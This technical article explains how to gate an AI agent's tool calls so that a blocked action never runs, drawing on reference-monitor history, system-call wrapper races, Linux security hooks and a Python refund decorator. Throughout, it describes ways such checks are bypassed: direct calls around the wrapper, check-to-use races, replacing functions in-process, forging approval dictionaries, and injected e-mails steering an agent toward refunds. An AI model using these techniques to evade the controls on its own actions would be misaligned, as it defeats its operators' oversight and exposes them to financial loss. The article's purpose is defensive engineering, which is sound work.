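# Mediated access for AI tool use: how to ensure that a blocked action never reaches the function that would carry it out

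## What must hold for a blocked tool call to have no effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so to send an e-mail or move money it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding program runs that function. Under mediated access, every request first passes through a trusted component, and the function runs only if that component permits it. People in computer security have worked on this arrangement since the early 1970s, when the concern was that some of the users sharing a machine might be hostile. With agents, the concern is the model, because strangers can influence its requests through the web pages, e-mails and documents it reads.

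The trusted component is called the authorization kernel and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The protected function is the code that performs the real action, and its effect is a change outside the agent that the agent cannot simply undo. For example, an online shop's customer-service agent has one dangerous tool, `send_refund(order, amount)`. A customer complains about order A-1001, the model requests a refund of 900 euros, and the kernel refuses. The refusal keeps the money in the shop's account only if the rest of the system meets several conditions.

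### From model output to money

The model's output first reaches a parser, which extracts the function name and the arguments. A dispatcher then looks up the name in a table of tools and calls the matching function. If that function is `send_refund`, it finds the original payment, builds a request to the payment provider, attaches the shop's secret key and sends it. The refund takes effect when the provider accepts the request. Before the request is sent, the refund is only data on the shop's own machine, and the program can discard it with no effect on the payment.

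*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces this path through the public source code of LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, three frameworks for building agents. All three resolve the tool name and then run the tool with the model's arguments. The code checks that the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right shape, for example that an amount is a number. A refund of 900 euros to the wrong person can pass these checks, and in the audited versions no default step after them compares the argument values with a policy.

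To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain's normal dispatch a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. The test used a mock backend and no real money, and the change went through. The identical request never reached the tool when it was routed through a checker with a list of verified accounts. The finding concerns the frameworks' default behavior. Developers can add an approval step themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic claims no specific vulnerability in any of the frameworks.

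Code can also call `send_refund` without going through the dispatcher. Because `send_refund` is an ordinary function, another tool, such as `close_complaint`, can call it directly, and so can a nightly job that retries failed payments. Any code that can try to start the protected function counts as a caller, whether or not a model is involved.

### Before the function, inside it, or afterwards

A check that runs before the function can sit in the dispatcher, in a wrapper (code that receives the call in the function's place) or in a separate server. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that suspends the call, computes the state the call would produce and tests that state against the policy. The monitor then either lets the tool run or discards the projected state and returns feedback to the agent.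 This works for callers that go through the monitor, but `close_complaint` takes a different route, so a check in the dispatcher never runs for it.

Moving the check into the first lines of `send_refund` covers that case, since every caller of the function now runs the check too. It also leaves less time for the arguments or the order to change between approval and use. However, code that has the payment key can still contact the provider without calling `send_refund`, and code in the same process may be able to alter the function. The check must also run before the function sends the request to the provider, because a later check can only record that the request was sent.

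The remaining option is to let the call run and deal with the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, discussed detection as "compromise recording". In their example, a flimsy file cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, so a thief can get the papers but the owner will see the broken cabinet. They noted that computer systems rarely use this approach because a clever attacker can undo logical damage and erase the records of it.

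Agent researchers have put more work into rollback. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use it. SagaLLM, a multi-agent planning system, prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order on failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a dedicated undo agent. How far rollback helps depends on the action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, from compensatable ones, such as sending a wrong notification that a second message can correct. It classes account deletion and completed financial settlements as irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) makes rollback a design principle but guarantees it only within the system's own domain, and calls for human approval before irreversible external actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still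 covered undoing an outside effect such as a payment.

In the refund case, the shop can ask the customer to return the money, but that is a new transaction and the customer may decline. Only a check that runs before the provider accepts the request can keep the money from leaving. If the kernel checks only dangerous tools, it needs a reliable way to identify them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites the standard's own warning not to rely on them unless they come from a trustworthy source.

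### The guarantee over execution traces

A trace is the sequence of events in one run: requests, decisions and executions, in the order in which they happen. The guarantee is then:

*A valid, unused allow decision for exactly f and a precedes every execution of function f with arguments a.*

"Valid" means that the kernel issued the decision and that it is still in force. "Unused" means that each execution needs its own decision. Formally, every event execute(f, a) must be paired with an earlier event allow(f, a), and no allow event can belong to two pairs. "Exactly" rules out a refund of 900 euros on an approval for 90. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) enforces this requirement by hashing the tool name and arguments at approval and recomputing the hash just before the tool runs.

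A weaker rule sounds almost the same: a denied call does not run. Four events are enough to separate them.

1. The agent loop submits `send_refund(A-1001, 900)`.
2. The kernel denies `send_refund(A-1001, 900)`.
3. `close_complaint` executes `send_refund(A-1001, 450)`.
4. `close_complaint` executes `send_refund(A-1001, 450)`.

The weaker rule holds throughout, because the kernel denied one call, for 900 euros, and that call never ran. The customer still received 900 euros. The weaker rule does not apply to events 3 and 4, because nobody submitted them to the kernel, but the guarantee fails at event 3. If the kernel had allowed one refund of 450 euros just before event 3, that event would have satisfied the guarantee, but event 4 would still have violated it because event 3 had used up the approval.

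Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, a company preprint, state both kinds of rule as separate invariants. One forbids any effect downstream of a denial. The other requires, for each effect, a unique earlier allow decision whose scope contains the capability in use. Even this requirement is looser than the guarantee above, because its scope is defined by capabilities, such as fetching a market price, rather than exact arguments, and its wording does not rule out two effects sharing the same decision. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for embedding agents in other software, requires a permission decision in the trace for every attempted tool call. This comes close to the guarantee if the runtime registers every attempt, but events 3 and 4 may never pass through the runtime.

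Any trace has this problem, because the guarantee concerns what happened and a log holds only what some component recorded. Rhodes and Kang's rule about denials cannot catch an unrecorded write after a denial, which they treat as a failure of trace completeness. They propose giving only one component the credentials for making changes. In the shop, one process would hold the payment key, and no other code could issue a refund, recorded or not.

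The guarantee belongs to the class of rules that a monitor can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Here, the bad thing is an execution with no matching allow decision. A violation of a safety property always appears within a finite part of the trace, and as *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) points out, nothing that happens later can correct it.

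*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents with irreversible actions. A gate that acts before execution and never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce exactly those safety policies whose state it can track. It cannot enforce "every payment eventually leads to a confirmation", because it cannot withdraw a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would also stop runs in which a confirmation would have followed. So a kernel can ensure that no refund is issued without permission, but it cannot ensure by gating alone that every refund leads to a notice to the customer. A kernel that refuses every call also satisfies the guarantee, so the agent's usefulness should be measured separately.

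### The reference monitor and its requirements

The classic requirements come from a study for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for a panel that had to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write hostile programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, which compares every reference to data, programs or devices with a list of authorized ones. It must satisfy three requirements:

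- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference, without exception.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson's counterexample was GCOS III, an operating system on a commercial machine of the time. Hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program relied on the system's supervisor for input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not run on every reference. The supervisor itself could not count as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine.

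According to Anderson, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and analysable. Everything that security depends on in this way later came to be called the trusted computing base, and a bug in any part of it can break the guarantee. If the shop exempts its nightly retry job from the kernel's check, the job becomes part of the trusted computing base. The same happens to all forty imported libraries if the kernel shares a Python process with them.

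Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of complete mediation requires a check for authority on every access to every object. The check must also apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a retry job would otherwise bypass it. They also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

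Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults says that a system should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted, which covers the cases nobody thought of. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate access, and someone soon notices, whereas normal use may never reveal an error in a list of exclusions, which tends to allow access that should be refused.

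An early version of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checker, let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). A test such as "refuse if the amount is above the ceiling" doesn't catch NaN, because comparing NaN with the ceiling returns false. The corrected version admits only a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and it treats any error during the check as a denial. This is usually called failing closed, which means refusing whenever the check is missing, broken or undecided.

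### Reach, forgery and correctness

Three questions about any check are easy to confuse: whether every call reaches it, whether a caller can forge its result, and whether that result is correct.

Many designs assume that tool calls cannot bypass the monitor. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither bypass nor disable it. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) mediates every call, provided that the deployment has no other path to the tools. These assumptions are reasonable in a paper about policies, but whoever deploys the system has to make them true.

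Forgery can happen at any point between the kernel's answer and the start of the function. If callers can write to the variable that holds the allow decision, they can approve their own calls. A caller might also reuse an old approval or change the arguments after approval. Permits, which are allow decisions stored as data tied to one call, are meant to prevent this.

The guarantee does not cover whether the decision to allow or block a call was correct. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization language with a formally verified core, states that its monitor checks that a reviewer's approval exists and uses it up, but does not check whether the reviewer judged well. Ray distinguishes rules that a program can compute exactly, such as whether transfers to one recipient have passed a daily cap, from rules that need a classifier that sometimes errs, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data. For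 any given information, there is a limit to how far a wrapper or a combination of classifiers can reduce missed violations without blocking more legitimate calls. For refunds, a program can compute exactly whether the amount exceeds what the customer paid, but judging whether a complaint is genuine needs a classifier.

Checking each message separately can also miss their combined risk. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which a classifier rates two messages as 45% and 25% likely to contain protected information. Both fall below a 50% threshold for each message, so the agent may send the material out. Yet the chance that at least one is sensitive is about 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70%.

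A good answer to one of these questions doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a perfect fraud classifier in the dispatcher does nothing about `close_complaint`, and a check that no caller can avoid will still pass a fraudulent refund if its policy is wrong.

### Kinds of caller

How hard it is to secure reach and prevent forgery depends on what the caller can do.

| Caller | What it can do | What can go wrong |
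| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative agent loop | Submits every call to the dispatcher, with whatever arguments the model proposes | The arguments are bad |
| The shop's own other code | Calls `send_refund` directly, usually by oversight | A second path has no check |
| Remote client | Sends any request to a tool server, without access to the server's memory | The request is fake, altered or a repeat |
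| Untrusted code in a separate process | Uses any file or connection that the operating system permits | It finds the key and contacts the payment provider itself |
| Hostile code in the same process | Reads memory, replaces functions, calls anything | It removes the check or forges the decision |

Mellafe Zuvic's threat model is the cooperative loop, in which the adversary controls content but not code. A malicious e-mail can lead the model to request a refund, but it cannot rewrite the dispatcher. A fairly simple check works well here, as long as every tool call goes through it. However, adding one tool can move the agent to the bottom row of the table. If the agent can run Python in its own process, the author of the e-mail may be able to choose code that runs alongside the kernel.

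Anderson's panel made a similar distinction between users who can only query a system and users who can write programs. It thought a secure query system was feasible on existing machines if the builders were trustworthy and users could do nothing except query. Once users could write general programs, existing systems offered no protection against a malicious user, and the defence had to lie in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs. For an agent that can run code, this puts the defence outside the process in which the code runs. The code must not be able to reach the kernel, the protected function or the payment key.

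## System call wrappers and the move to checks inside Linux

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to ask the operating-system kernel, the privileged core that controls the machine. Each such request is a system call. Nearly everything a program does to files and networks goes through system calls, so they look like a natural place for a check that the program cannot avoid.

Wrappers around system calls were a popular way to add security to operating systems in the 1990s and 2000s, according to a Cambridge lecture by Watson (2014). MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) describes the kind of problem that Janus, an early wrapper, addressed. The Netscape browser displayed PostScript documents with a viewer called Ghostscript, and a document could make Ghostscript read and write other files or start programs. An AI agent that reads a stranger's e-mail faces much the same risk.

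### Where the wrapper sits

For security, system calls have to be intercepted inside the operating-system kernel, or at least with its help. Programs usually make these calls through small functions in the standard C library, so the easiest way to intercept them is to replace the library with a modified one. But as Jain and Sekar (2000) explained in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, a program can bypass the library by triggering the system call directly with a machine instruction, just as `close_complaint` can call `send_refund` without the dispatcher.

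On Linux, Janus initially relied on the system's debugging interface, which turned out to be a poor fit for hostile programs. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes a later version with two parts. A small module inside the operating-system kernel intercepts calls, and an ordinary program outside it reads the policy and decides. When a confined process tries to open a file, the following happens:

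1. The call enters the operating-system kernel, where a hook hands it to the Janus module.
2. The module puts the process to sleep and notifies the Janus program.
3. The Janus program fetches the details of the call, compares them with the policy and returns its decision.
4. If the decision is to allow, the operating-system kernel carries out the call. Otherwise the process receives an error.

Systrace, which shipped with OpenBSD and NetBSD, had a very similar design. A process could no longer skip the check by avoiding the library. However, the policy program and the operating-system kernel each had to interpret the call and could interpret it differently.

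### Duplicated state and indirect paths

Garfinkel wrote his paper after rewriting Janus several times. Some of Janus's faults arose because it kept its own copy of facts that the operating system already had. In his example, a web server may accept TCP connections on port 80 but may not use UDP there. Programs refer to their network sockets by number, and Janus recorded each socket's protocol under its number when the program created the socket. But Unix also has a call that makes one number refer to another number's socket, and Janus didn't track it. A program could therefore make a number that Janus had listed as TCP refer to a UDP socket, then attach that socket to port 80.

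Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people looked it over, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to get the socket's protocol from the operating-system kernel when making the decision.

File names caused similar trouble. A name such as `../foo` can refer to different files depending on the process's current directory, on symbolic links (files that redirect to other files) and on what the process sees as the root of the file system. Janus first worked out the full name itself and got some of these cases wrong. The later version used the operating-system kernel's code to resolve names in the context of the monitored process, which also removed several hundred lines from the policy program.

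A second group of faults came from indirect paths to the same resource. A wrapper can guard every call that opens or renames a file and still overlook these:

- A crashing program can create a file, because the system saves a copy of its memory to disk.
- One process can hand an open file to another through a local socket, and the recipient never has to open it.
- A helper process that looks up user accounts may reveal files that the policy never meant to expose.

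Each of these violates complete mediation, and the remedy is to find every path and either check it or close it. Garfinkel considered knowing all the paths one of the main difficulties with an interface as complex as Unix's.

Refusing a call can also be unsafe if the program carries on as though the call had succeeded. Many services start with administrator rights and then give them up through a system call. If the wrapper refuses that call and the service doesn't notice, the service keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services on a casual look. He advised either allowing calls that reduce a program's rights or stopping the program.

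### The race between check and use

Even if the wrapper understands a call perfectly, the call can change during the check-to-use gap, the interval between approving a call and executing it. This gap affects only some system call arguments. The operating-system kernel copies plain numbers as soon as the call arrives. For file names and network addresses, the program passes only a memory location, and the kernel copies the contents just before it needs them. A wrapper that examines a file name reads it earlier, in a separate operation, so the name can change between the two reads.

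Two threads of one program share memory, so one thread can change the name while the other waits. Suppose the policy permits reading `/tmp/foo` and nothing else:

1. Thread A asks to open a file. The name in memory is `/tmp/foo`.
2. The wrapper suspends thread A and reads `/tmp/foo`.
3. The wrapper finds `/tmp/foo` in the policy and approves the call.
4. Thread B, which is still running, changes the name in memory to `/etc/shadow`, the system's password file.
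5. The operating-system kernel resumes thread A's call, reads the name from memory and opens `/etc/shadow`.

The trace violates the guarantee because it contains an allow decision for `/tmp/foo` but an execution for `/etc/shadow`. Thread A submitted its call, nobody forged the decision, and the decision was correct for the name that the wrapper read. If the wrapper also keeps the log, the log will show a permitted access to `/tmp/foo`.

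Janus closed this gap by having its module copy the name into the operating-system kernel's own memory as soon as a call arrived. Both the Janus program and the kernel then used that copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. Agent systems that bind an approval to the exact arguments have the same goal.

A copy fixes the text of the name but not the file to which it refers. If `/tmp/foo` is a symbolic link to a permitted file during the check, another process can redirect it before the open takes place. Garfinkel worked through three rules that might prevent this:

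- Janus could forbid programs to create links to protected files, but a program could still rename a link that already existed.
- If Janus also forbade renaming links, a program could rename a whole directory and put another in its place.
- Janus could refuse to open links at all, but the available option covered only the last part of a path, and any earlier part could be a link too.

Garfinkel concluded that forbidding particular calls did not seem to be a general solution. He preferred that programs open files in an easily verified way, for instance through a trusted proxy process that opens the files for them. Janus did not support multithreaded programs.

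### Watson's tests of three wrapper systems

Garfinkel found races while building one tool. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) tested whether attackers could use such races against systems built by others. Watson noted that wrappers appear to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, since they run with the kernel's protection, sit on the path of every call and avoid complex changes to the system. He tried attacks on three wrapper systems, one of them with two policies.

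| System | Tested on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit | FreeBSD 4.11 | 16 of 23 wrappers had at least one vulnerability |
| Systrace with Sudo's monitor mode, which logs commands | NetBSD and OpenBSD | The log showed different commands from those that ran |
| Systrace with Sysjail, which confines processes | NetBSD and OpenBSD | A process used a network address outside its confinement |
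| CerbNG | FreeBSD 4.8 | The log of executed commands contained false entries |

Watson looked for arguments that the wrapper and the operating-system kernel read separately from the program's memory. A second process sharing this memory then changed the argument between the two reads. For the toolkit, he confirmed that the attack worked on some wrappers and inspected the code of the rest, so the figure of 16 comes from both attacks and code review.

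The gaps in the toolkit were often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or less than five microseconds on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. Systrace consults a separate process, so its gaps exceeded 100,000 cycles, and with Sudo the gap was over 430,000, or about 130 microseconds. The length of the gap made no measurable difference to the attacker, whose races succeeded every time. A faster check would not have helped. The attacks also worked on single-processor machines, because the operating-system kernel sometimes pauses in the middle of a call to wait for the disk, and the attacker's process can run during the pause.

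Two wrappers without vulnerabilities relied on nothing in the program's memory, which also helps explain the results. One counted system calls by their number, and the other refused all privileged operations based on an identity held by the operating-system kernel. Some of the vulnerable wrappers tried to make a call safe by replacing its argument, but the attacker could change the argument again afterwards.

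Several developers had already tried to repair the design:

- CerbNG made the memory that held the arguments read-only during the call. This can disrupt honest programs that keep other data in the same block of memory, and Watson found several flaws in the protection itself.
- Systrace copied arguments into a reserved area of the process's memory. Threads share that area, and on OpenBSD a program could replace it with memory that other processes could write to.
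- A third proposal was to detect a changed argument after the call and undo the damage. Watson doubted that this could work for calls with complex side effects, such as deleting a file or opening a connection.

Watson didn't test Janus, which kept its copy of the arguments out of the program's reach, so his results don't apply to it directly. But he also objected that copying an argument protects its value and not its meaning, as Garfinkel's symbolic links illustrate. He thought that a wrapper was in the wrong place to coordinate with the kernel, and that the checks should move into the kernel, where they can hold the same locks as the operation they protect.

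### Hooks beside the object

Linux developers had begun this move several years earlier. In March 2001, the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its system of stricter access controls, at a meeting of Linux kernel developers, according to Smalley, Fraser and Vance in the Linux documentation. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, appeared to accept the need for such controls but wanted a general framework that let different security projects supply their own policies.

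Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) describe the resulting framework in *Linux Security Modules*. They rejected checks at the system call boundary because these are open to races, may have to duplicate the operating system's code and may not have all the information needed for a decision. Their framework instead places hooks throughout the Linux kernel. A hook is a call to the security module just before the kernel uses one of its internal objects, such as a file or a process.

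Before a file hook runs, the Linux kernel copies the file's name, follows any links and finds its own internal record of the file. The kernel passes that record to the module, and the operation then uses the same record. If thread B changes the name in memory at this point, or another process redirects a link, the kernel still opens the same file.

The function that creates directories first locks the parent directory and runs the ordinary permission checks. It then calls the hook with the parent directory, the new entry and the requested access rights. If the hook returns an error, the function exits without creating anything. Otherwise, it passes the same three values to the code that creates the directory. It holds the lock until the directory has been created or the attempt has failed. In the refund example, the equivalent is a check inside `send_refund`, with the order locked until the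 payment request has gone out.

A hook's position determines what information it can use. Wright and colleagues added specific hooks further along the execution path rather than rely on one in the general function that checks permissions. Many operations already call that function, but it doesn't have the name of a new file or the type of operation under way.

Most hooks let a module refuse a request that Linux was about to grant, but not grant one that Linux has already refused, because Linux doesn't call the module after a refusal. This makes it harder for a faulty module to grant access by mistake. The module still has full access to kernel memory, however, so it is part of the trusted computing base, and the framework does nothing to contain a bad one.

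The hooks slowed most tests only slightly. Compiling the Linux kernel took at most 0.3% longer, while a web server handled about 5 to 7% fewer connections per second, mainly because of the hooks on network traffic. With SELinux's actual policy checks, the server handled about 16% fewer connections per second on one processor and 21% fewer on two.

The framework had few detailed hooks for low-level network components such as routing tables, because adding them would have required invasive changes to the code. Wright and colleagues acknowledged that checking these components at a higher level could bring back check-to-use races.

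### Searching for missing hooks

A system call wrapper has one clear boundary to cover, but the hooks inside Linux are spread through the source code. Developers placed them by hand, so a single omission could leave an operation unprotected. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) showed how a program could check for complete mediation by looking for a hook before every sensitive operation on files, processes, sockets and other controlled objects.

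They used CQUAL, a tool that finds bugs in C programs by adding labels to the types of variables. The method has three rules:

- A variable that refers to a controlled object starts out as "unchecked".
- A hook changes the label to "checked".
- A function that performs a sensitive operation on an object accepts only a "checked" one.

CQUAL then reports an error if any sequence of function calls could carry an unchecked object to a function that requires a checked one. It works from the source code, without running the program. If the shop applied the method to refunds, `send_refund` would accept only a checked refund, and the direct call from `close_complaint` would appear as an error before anyone deployed the code.

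Linux was too large for Zhang and colleagues to label by hand, so they modified a compiler to find the relevant variables and wrote scripts to insert the labels. CQUAL ignores the order of statements within a function, so the scripts replaced each variable with a new, checked one after its hook, and a further analysis confirmed that the code could not jump around the hook. They also had to ensure that no variable received a new object between the hook and the operation. If one had, the hook would have approved one object and the operation would have used another, as in the race over file names.

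Zhang and colleagues counted 57 variables in the file system code that led to errors, along 73 call paths. These errors were not necessarily security flaws, since some involved operations that the Linux kernel starts for its own purposes. The team showed that one of the flaws was exploitable and sent the findings and a patch to the framework's developers, who included the fix in later releases.

Another report concerned files that a program has mapped into its memory. Each ordinary read triggers a check, but a program that has mapped a file can keep reading it after the file's security attributes change. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that reuse the result of an earlier check.

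The tool could miss errors even if it reported none. Its analysis excluded global variables, which made up less than 2% of controlled objects, and assumed that programs could reach sensitive data only through the types of object on its list. The analysis also tests only whether some hook runs before an operation. To test whether the right hooks run, the team needed a list of the checks that each operation requires, which they took from an earlier tool that monitored Linux while it ran. Such a tool covers only the code that its test programs run.

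### What Linux's maintainers warn about today

Linux still lets one process decide on another's system calls. Its seccomp facility runs a small filter inside the operating-system kernel. The filter can read a call's number and its plain numeric arguments, but not a file name in the program's memory. Since Linux 5.0, the filter can suspend the call and notify a separate supervisor process, which can read that memory.

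The supervisor can perform the action itself and return the result or, since Linux 5.5, tell the kernel to continue with the original call. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that this mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". An attacker can rewrite the arguments while the call waits for the supervisor's answer, the race that Garfinkel described in 2003. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after a report from Jann Horn of Google.

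The intended use is for a supervisor with more rights to help a program with fewer. For example, the manager of a container (an isolated environment for running programs) can mount a disk that the program inside cannot. The supervisor should let the program's original call continue only if the operating-system kernel or another mechanism would still block the call if its arguments were changed to something dangerous. This also limits what agent monitors can safely do with system calls, because a file name can change after the supervisor approves it and before the kernel reads it.

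If the supervisor performs the action itself, it can use its own copy of the arguments, much like Garfinkel's proxy. After each read of the program's memory, it still has to confirm that the program is waiting on the same call, because a signal can interrupt the call and the program may then reuse that memory. The maintainers also describe a bypass that involves no race. If the existing filters let a program install further filters, it can add one whose return value takes precedence over the notification, and the supervisor is not notified of the call.

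## A Python decorator around a tool function

The system call wrappers kept their policy in memory that the restricted program could not write to. An agent program usually lacks that separation. The tools, the policy and the loop that handles the model's output often share one Python process. A common way to add a check there is a decorator, Python syntax that makes a function's name refer to a wrapped version of the function.

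Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *Implementing Permission-Gated Tool Calling in Python Agents* gives a typical example. Its decorator prints a dangerous function's name and arguments, asks a person to type "y" or "n", and runs the function only after a "y". The tutorial demonstrates this on a function that simulates deleting a database table, and recommends the pattern for production use. Whether it would protect the shop's refunds depends on a few lines of code and on what else runs in the process.

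### The decorator and three calls

The shop's version asks a policy function instead of a person:

```python
import functools
import inspect

class NotExecuted(Exception):
    """The protected function did not start."""

def require_allow(policy, name, order, amount):
    try:
        verdict = policy(name, order, amount)
    except Exception as error:
        raise NotExecuted("policy error") from error
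    if verdict is not True:
        raise NotExecuted("denied")

def guarded(policy):
    def decorate(func):
        if inspect.iscoroutinefunction(func):
            @functools.wraps(func)
            async def wrapper(order, amount):
                require_allow(policy, func.__name__, order, amount)
                return await func(order, amount)
        else:
            @functools.wraps(func)
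            def wrapper(order, amount):
                require_allow(policy, func.__name__, order, amount)
                return func(order, amount)
        return wrapper
    return decorate

def refund_policy(name, order, amount):
    return name == "send_refund" and 0 < amount <= refundable(order)

@guarded(refund_policy)
def send_refund(order, amount):
    ...  # contacts the payment provider
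```

When Python reaches the last definition, it creates the original function, passes it to `decorate` and assigns the name `send_refund` to the wrapper that `decorate` returns. Any code that looks up the name afterwards, including `close_complaint` and the nightly retry job, gets the wrapper.

The function `refundable` looks up what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds. Suppose that this is 90 euros for order A-1001.

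- The model requests 90 euros. The policy returns `True`, the wrapper calls the original function, and the payment provider receives the request.
- The model requests 900 euros. The policy returns `False`, and the wrapper raises `NotExecuted` without calling the original function.
- The model requests 90 euros while the order database is down. The lookup fails inside the policy, and the wrapper again raises `NotExecuted`, this time with the reason "policy error".

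### Details that decide whether it works

The test `verdict is not True` makes denial the default. If a developer forgets to return a value from the policy, Python supplies `None` and the refund does not run. The more common test, `if verdict:`, would accept anything that Python treats as true, including the text "denied". The policy also describes what it permits rather than what it forbids, so it refuses NaN, which got past an early version of ScopeGate.

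If the policy raises an exception, the refund is stopped even without the `try` block, because the exception ends the wrapper before it calls the function. The `try` block only labels the failure clearly. It would be dangerous to catch the exception, log it and continue, because the next line makes the payment.

The `try` block must also end before the call to `send_refund`. If the connection drops after the provider accepts a refund, `send_refund` raises an error even though the money has gone. If the wrapper also labelled that error "not executed", the agent might retry and pay twice. The loop should report the result as unknown until somebody has checked with the provider.

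Asynchronous functions need their own branch in the decorator. Calling one returns a coroutine, an object that does the work only when the program awaits it. An ordinary wrapper would check the refund when the caller creates the coroutine, and the payment might start much later, which widens the check-to-use gap. An asynchronous wrapper checks the refund when the work begins. An asynchronous policy can cause a worse bug. If the wrapper doesn't await it, the verdict is an unfinished coroutine, which Python treats as true, so `if verdict:` would approve every refund. The stricter test would deny every refund, so someone would soon notice the bug.

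Two refunds running at once can still both pass the check before either reduces the refundable amount. Each has its own allow decision, so the guarantee over traces holds, but the customer receives 180 euros. Locking the order from the check until the payment succeeds or fails prevents this, as with directories in Linux.

How the decorator reports a refusal also matters. The tutorial's decorator returns an error message as ordinary text, in the same way as the message "SUCCESS". A language model would probably understand the difference, but `close_complaint` might check only that the call returned, then mark the complaint as refunded and e-mail the customer. If the decorator raises an exception instead, `close_complaint` is interrupted unless its author deliberately handles the exception. The agent loop can turn the exception into a result for the model with a separate status field. The shop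 can then base its confirmation e-mails on that field instead of the model's account.

### Ways around the wrapper in ordinary code

This decorator works when a cooperative agent loop calls the wrapped function. The shop's other code causes more problems, usually by accident.

Code that holds a reference to the original function can call it without going through the wrapper, which breaks complete mediation. Some programs apply their wrappers at start-up instead of at the definition, and a module that imported `send_refund` before then keeps the original function. The code above also leaves a reference, because `functools.wraps`, the standard helper that preserves a function's name and description, stores the original function on the wrapper. For code that isn't meant to evade the check, the remedy is to wrap the function where it is defined, give the original no other name and search the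 program for code that bypasses the wrapper.

A developer may also register a tool without the decorator. If a colleague adds `send_partial_refund` and forgets `@guarded`, no error appears and tests of normal refunds still pass. Putting decorators in the wrong order can also leave a tool unguarded. Python applies them from the bottom up, so if a framework's registration decorator is below `@guarded`, the framework may register the raw function. Both mistakes again break complete mediation, and the system fails open because a missing check permits the call. A better registration function would apply the wrapper itself and stop the program from starting if a tool has no policy.

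Another function may have the same effect. A general tool for web requests could contact the payment provider directly if it can obtain the key. Even if that tool has its own decorator, its policy may permit any web address the shop uses. Every function then has a check, but complete mediation fails for payments because money can leave without being checked against the refund policy. The remedy is to put the refund check at the narrowest point that all payments pass through and give the payment key only to the code at that point.

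A remote client's request to a tool server goes through the wrapper if the server calls `send_refund` by name. However, the wrapper receives only an order and an amount, so it cannot identify the sender or detect a repeated request. The server has to authenticate the client and pass the client's identity to the policy. Untrusted code in a separate process can issue a refund without calling `send_refund` if it can read the payment key from a file. A decorator cannot prevent this, so the operating system has to restrict what the process can access.

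### Hostile code in the same process

Python lets running code assign a new function to almost any name. Hostile code in the process can therefore replace `send_refund` with an unchecked version, or replace the policy so that it approves everything. In the decorator above, all wrapped tools share `require_allow`, so replacing it would disable every check. The decorator therefore lacks tamper resistance, which requires putting the check where hostile code cannot change it.

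Some libraries do not run the protected function. They return a verdict as an editable dictionary with an entry such as `allowed`, and leave the caller to act on it. Any code that handles the dictionary before the call can forge approval by changing the entry from false to true. Among honest components, the same code should make both the decision and the call, as the decorator does, so that no verdict is passed between them. If the decision has to be passed, it needs protection such as a signature, which a later section covers.

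*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) illustrates both attacks and adds a simpler one, in which the agent's program never imports the safety library. None of the three needs a bug in the library. They work because the agent and the library have the same privileges, and imports, assignments and dictionary changes are normal operations for any code in the process. Son concludes that hardening the library, for instance with signed checks, cannot prevent these attacks, because the agent's process can undo whatever the library sets up. In Son's view, a check can govern the agent only if it runs where the agent's code cannot reach it. Son's own check runs inside Anima OS, an experimental operating system that a later section examines.

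Python's own history supports the argument. Victor Stinner spent three years on pysandbox, a project to run untrusted Python code safely inside a normal Python process. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) told Python's developers that the design itself was unsafe, as several of them had warned him. When another developer in the thread remarked that operating system sandboxes were more secure but not portable, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2013), replied that he did not believe in portable security. The pysandbox project page now recommends running Python inside a sandbox instead of building a sandbox inside Python.

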